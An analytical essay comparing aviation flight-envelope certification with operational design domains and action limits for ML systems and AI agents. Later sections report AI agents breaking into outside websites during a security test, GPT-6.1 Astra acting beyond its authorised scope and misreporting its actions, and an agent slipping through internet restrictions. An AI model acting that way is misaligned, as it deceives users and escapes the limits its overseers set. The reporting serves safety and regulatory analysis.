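A flight envelope is a good model for the domain of DLR's collision-avoidance network, whose inputs are a few physical quantities that instruments can measure. It is a weaker model for a network that processes camera images, and weaker still for a general-purpose language model that people can ask to do almost anything.

### Features nobody listed

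Engineers know why speed, load factor and altitude belong in a flight envelope. Each affects the aeroplane through aerodynamic forces, and the equations for those forces have few terms. Pilots understand the limits much as the designers do.

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper from the University of York, Ryan and McDermid argue that machine learning lacks these advantages. People describe a driving domain in terms of roads, weather and other traffic, but the network receives arrays of numbers and may sort them by features no person would think to name. In one of their examples, an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. A written domain for city driving could include buildings, buses and daylight and still give a reviewer no reason to expect this error.

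Their more serious example is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The system repeatedly reclassified her and lost information about her path. This example supports their argument less well, because the NTSB found that the developers had not designed the system to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so a more complete human-written domain might have helped.

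Ryan and McDermid think that tightening the written domain or collecting more data will "plug a few more holes" at best, and may give developers false confidence. They propose using the written domain to design the model, then examining the trained model to find out where it actually works. Developers would deal with gaps between the two elsewhere in the system where they could, and retrain only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better remedy. Ryan and McDermid describe no trial of this approach and say they are unsure how feasible it is.

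The runway and taxiing experiments give their argument some support. The runway detector erred almost as often inside its written approach cone as outside it, so the cone was almost useless for predicting where the network worked. TaxiNet's trouble with the aircraft's own shadow is an even better example, since a person steering along the same runway would hardly notice the shadow.

Kaakai and colleagues had already allowed for missing variables with their category of novelty data. When testing or experience in service reveals such data, developers redefine the domain, for instance by adding the sun's angle as a variable. This is a reasonable answer when the discovery comes in a simulator, but less reassuring when it comes in service, where a monitor may not detect such data.

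Another answer is to use the kernel method of Christensen and colleagues, which relies on records of real operation instead of experts' lists. But the records contain only the parameters somebody chose to measure, and they show where data exist, not where the model is correct. Both answers would improve the written domain, but neither resolves the central York objection.

The York proposal has its own difficulty. If interrogation shows that a network relies on a certain texture at the edge of the picture, developers have to translate this into a condition that a sensor can check or a pilot can avoid, and there may be no such condition. Ryan and McDermid acknowledge the translation problem.

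Aviation has missed variables too. Appendix C has no variable for whether the flaps were extended while the ice formed, which turned out to matter on Flight 4184. But once investigators suspected the flaps, they could explain the effect by the angle at which drops strike the wing, and they had fairly few other possible causes to check. The collision-avoidance study had five variables to consider, while a black-and-white image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million. Developers have no theory that would let them work out which combinations of those pixels the network has learned to use.

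### Between the test points

Test pilots can't fly every weight and speed, so engineers test some points and interpolate between them. Suppose an aeroplane stalls at 100 knots when it weighs 40,000 pounds and at 111.8 knots when it weighs 50,000. A straight line between the two points gives 105.9 knots at 45,000 pounds. Stall speed rises with the square root of weight, so the true figure is 106.1 knots, about 0.2 knots higher. Engineers can be confident of this without another flight because they know the shape of the curve.

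Flight 4184 shows how interpolating between test results can fail. In the freezing drizzle tests after the crash, the ailerons reversed only above 11 degrees angle of attack when the flap setting stayed the same. Anyone interpolating between those results would have expected normal ailerons at 8 degrees. But when the test crew retracted the flaps after ice had formed, the reversal came as early as 7 degrees, and in the accident it came earlier still and without warning.

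Aircraft do not behave smoothly in all flight conditions. Engineers have the advantage of knowing many of the conditions where they don't, such as the stall and the approach to the speed of sound, and they deliberately send test pilots through them. Before the Roselawn crash, they knew that ailerons could reverse, but not that a ridge of ice could cause this at an angle of attack used in ordinary flight.

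Neural networks are often smooth in the mathematical sense that a small enough change in the input produces a small change in the output. The difficulty is that "small enough" may be very small indeed, and developers seldom know where. If they can prove that the error changes by no more than L for each unit of change in the input, then for an input at distance d from a tested one,

error ≤ error at the tested input + L × d.

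Suppose a taxiing network is tested at every metre across a runway, with everything else unchanged, so that no position is more than 0.5 metres from a test. If L, the most the error can change per metre moved, is 0.2 metres, the error between tests can exceed the error at the nearest test by at most 0.1 metres. But the network's input is a picture rather than a position, and a shadow falling across the runway changes thousands of pixels even when the aircraft stays where it is. The new picture may be so far from any tested one that the limit on the error is too loose to be useful.

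The FAA's expectations for learned systems cover both parts of this calculation. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) lists six properties that the agency wants applicants to set requirements for and then demonstrate. One is sensitivity, the change in output for a small change in input, which corresponds to L. Another is data completeness, the requirement that development data cover the valid inputs, which keeps d small. The FAA has also objected that the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard focuses on how developers build a model rather than on the finished model. The taxiing tests suggest that this objection is fair, since a careful process can still produce a network that makes errors because of a shadow.

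EASA asks for "quantifiable generalization bounds", which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data its developers used. These bounds usually apply to average performance. If clear afternoons made up 1% of operations, a network could fail on all of them and still have an average failure rate close to 1%.

Engineers usually check that their tests have run every part of a program, which can expose a branch that nobody tried. This check doesn't help with neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input activates all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

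### Approving a changed design

After type certification, an aeroplane's design stays fixed until the regulator accepts a change. Section 21.93 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and a major change as any other. The manufacturer can have its type certificate amended to cover a major change, and another company can apply for a supplemental certificate. If the change is so extensive that the regulator would have to examine almost the whole aeroplane again, § 21.19 requires a new type certificate.

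Under § 21.101, the changed aeroplane must generally meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. The manufacturer may keep to older rules in areas the change does not affect, or where newer rules would be impractical or add little to safety. The process can be quick; ATR had its longer de-icing boots certified within months of the Roselawn crash. But old weaknesses can remain, because an unaffected part of the design may never have to meet a rule written after an accident.

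The process depends on engineers knowing which parts of the aircraft a change will not affect. A longer de-icing boot may alter the airflow over the wing, but it does not weaken the tail. Retraining, however, can adjust every weight in a neural network at once. Suppose a model fails 200 of 10,000 test scenarios and a retrained version fails only 100, but 60 of those are scenarios the old version handled. A monitor designed around the old failures may miss the new ones, and users who learned when to distrust the old version will misjudge when to distrust the new one.

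Ryan and McDermid argue that if retraining substantially shifts the conditions in which a model actually works, engineers have to revise the safety measures around it and perhaps the design of the whole system. They want developers to limit such shifts as far as possible. For railways, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that retraining a model after its inputs have drifted also means putting the written domain through change management, which it calls "costly and long".

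For now, aviation regulators avoid much of this by accepting only frozen models. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, whose training has finished, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting in service, and it will start with learned systems. EASA's initial position was to accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and to exclude software at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

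Collins Aerospace has taken a learned system partway through the American certification process. Its network recommends a cruising altitude and replaces a slower conventional calculation. Collins described to the FAA the network, its operational design domain, its training data and process, and its test results, and the two agreed on how the company could show compliance. But the network is at level D, the lowest of the four levels with safety requirements, and the pilot can ignore its recommendation. The case is useful evidence that existing procedures can accommodate a frozen network, but it provides little evidence about one that steers the aircraft.

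EASA's proposed rules for changes resemble those for airframes. Developers must document how they produced each version of a model, from data collection to the final training run. If they change the computer the model runs on or their development tools, the earlier approval does not carry over automatically, and they must analyse the impact and decide which evidence to renew. They would have to treat a retrained model as a changed design but, unlike airframe designers, would find it hard to argue that any of its behaviour is unaffected.

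A camera system's surroundings keep changing after developers freeze its model. Airports repaint their markings and cities get new kinds of vehicle, whereas air flows over a wing as it did in 1994. Developers of a camera system may therefore have to choose, as aircraft designers seldom do, between keeping a model whose evidence is out of date and gathering the evidence again for a new one.

### What people learn from incidents

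Aviation's limits improve partly because people have to report problems. US operators must immediately notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, including flight control failures. Section 21.3 requires manufacturers to report certain defects to the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that they have occurred. In Europe, crews, maintenance engineers and air traffic controllers have 72 hours to report a wider range of events. Accident investigators are independent of the manufacturer and use flight recorders to find out what the aeroplane was doing.

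None of this guarantees that anyone draws the right conclusion, as the ATR 42 incidents before Roselawn showed. Crews may also fail to make required reports, as Voepass crews did when they left the boot fault out of the log. CENIPA used flight recordings, not pilots' written reports, to establish how common the ignored alerts were.

For AI systems outside such industries, reporting duties are newer and narrower. In 2021 the US road safety regulator ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. According to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, the European Union's AI Act has requirements for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, which include reporting serious incidents, such as accidents, misuse and malfunctions, to the EU's AI Office or national authorities, along with the corrective measures taken.

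In the summer of 2026, hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) were working on a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, says the Australian government and the United Nations later discovered that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive techniques to get into their websites. Many of the publicly known incidents that year involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. A reporting duty that began only when a product went on sale would miss them, just as an aviation rule that covered only airline flights would miss accidents on test flights.

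Incident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how often people used the system and in what conditions. Ten failures in ten thousand uses require a different response than ten in ten million. Airlines count their flights, even if they don't count encounters with freezing drizzle. An AI company may have detailed usage logs, but outsiders generally can't see them.

In one respect, learned systems could be easier to investigate than aircraft. After Roselawn, investigators needed a tanker aircraft and months of flying to produce something like the ice on the wing. If developers have kept the exact input and version of a frozen model, they can rerun the failure the same afternoon and change one feature at a time to find the cause. The TaxiNet researchers did this when they switched off the shadows in their simulator. In its guidance, EASA already asks developers of aviation systems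 to record data for monitoring safety in service and investigating accidents. An agent's failure is harder to replay if the agent has altered outside websites.

### Stating a domain for a general-purpose model

A chatbot developer can't list the conditions its product will meet the way DLR listed airspeeds and traffic densities, because the same model may summarise a contract and answer questions about a rash. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that this range of uses makes it intractable to assess such a model's safety in general. She compares this with type certification, in which regulators approve a particular aircraft design under particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle for every purpose.

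Her remedy is to assess each intended use separately. For each one, the assessors work through five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at risk. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier that may miss cancers on skin that isn't white, because its training data underrepresent some groups of patients. Assessors would find that problem if the domain specified the patients, but not if it were defined only as "medical images".

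*Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) also proposes narrowing the task before making a claim. It would place every claim about an agent within a hierarchy, such as household work, then handling objects, then handling them indoors. A developer who had tested only that branch could not claim success at household navigation. This would make results easier to compare, but it sets no safety threshold, and two tasks on the same branch may differ in ways that affect the model's performance.

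A serious objection to relying on intended use is that general-purpose models can pose threats through their underlying capabilities, whatever their developers intend them for, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues. A model sold for office work may still be able to help someone attack a computer network, and a domain limited to office work will not deter that person. Flight manuals, by contrast, are written for licensed pilots, who normally want to arrive safely. To address such risks, the EU's AI Act bases some duties on a model's capabilities and the computing power used to train it, not only on how companies deploy it.

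These positions are compatible if one applies to specific systems and the other to general-purpose models. A hospital can reasonably demand a stated domain for a system that reads its scans, even when the system includes a general-purpose model. The model's developer also needs to assess what the model could do when other people use it, and no list of approved uses can replace that assessment. Nobody has produced a domain for the general-purpose model itself that is broad enough to describe its use and narrow enough to test.

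### Limits on conditions and limits on actions

For agents, a more promising approach is to limit what they can do. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, which may edit files, run commands and use the internet, from domain-specific ones. An airline's customer service agent, for example, might only be able to look up tickets and issue refunds. Its developers can list every tool it has, even though they can't predict everything customers will type.

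Aircraft have limits on conditions, such as staying out of freezing rain, and limits on actions, such as not extending the flaps above 185 knots. An operational design domain in the car industry's sense covers only conditions, so an agent could stay within its domain while doing something nobody had authorised.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate the two explicitly for agents built on language models. The operational design domain determines whether an agent may act at all in the present state of the world. Within it, an "autonomy envelope" determines how much freedom the agent has:

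E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H)

Here ŵ is the estimated state of the world, L the level of autonomy, Π the set of permitted actions and tools, and H how long the agent may continue before a check. The envelope can shrink as conditions worsen. In their example, a care robot must visit three rooms. The corridor to one room is dim but within the domain, so the robot may use it at reduced speed. Another room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit.

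The closed room also shows that the distinction is not always clear. Bensalem and colleagues count access restrictions as part of the domain, although they are rules about what the robot may do. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of limit require different evidence. Engineers need sensors to establish that a corridor is too dark, but whether a room is off limits depends on who has authorised what.

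They would check a plan against the user's instructions and applicable rules, then against the domain, and then continuously as the machine moves. If a plan correctly passes the first check with a probability of 0.99, and each later check with the same probability given that it correctly passed the earlier ones, it correctly passes all three with a probability of 0.99³, or about 0.97. The paper acknowledges that estimating these probabilities is an open problem for an agent whose successive actions depend on one another. It presents an architecture and argues for it, but does not present a tested system.

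OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra shows why limits on actions need separate attention. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that one problem was "scope authorization". According to Mint, the model would proceed with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. This could happen without unusual conditions, during an ordinary task on an ordinary computer.

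The other problem was honesty. The model did not always tell users accurately what it had or had not done. This makes the first problem worse, because a user who relies on the model's account may not find out that it exceeded its authority. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than its predecessor in both respects, so it is also an example of how an updated model can improve overall while getting worse in ways that matter for safety.

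Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "laziness", where a model gives up as soon as it meets an obstacle. Users may approve an agent's requests without reading them if it has to ask before every step, but they have no chance to refuse if it never has to ask.

OpenAI has since claimed that GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model released in October, is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in place of the version it had held back. The claim about GPT-6.1 Terra only compares it with the previous model and doesn't set a limit. A regulator would want to know how often the model exceeds its authority, on which tasks, and what stops it when it does.

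Training a model to stay within its scope is like training pilots to obey a placard. Removing a tool is closer to fly-by-wire protection, because a command to use that tool has no effect, whatever the model outputs. OpenAI used this stronger limit after a separate incident in September, when an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company paused training of its most capable models and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

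Even a strict list of tools allows some harmful actions. The airline's agent has permission to issue refunds, so it could refund the wrong customer, or hundreds of customers. Its developers could cap the amount or require a person to approve large refunds. The more useful an agent's tools are, the more such rules it needs. An agent that can run any command on a computer has too many possible actions for anyone to list.
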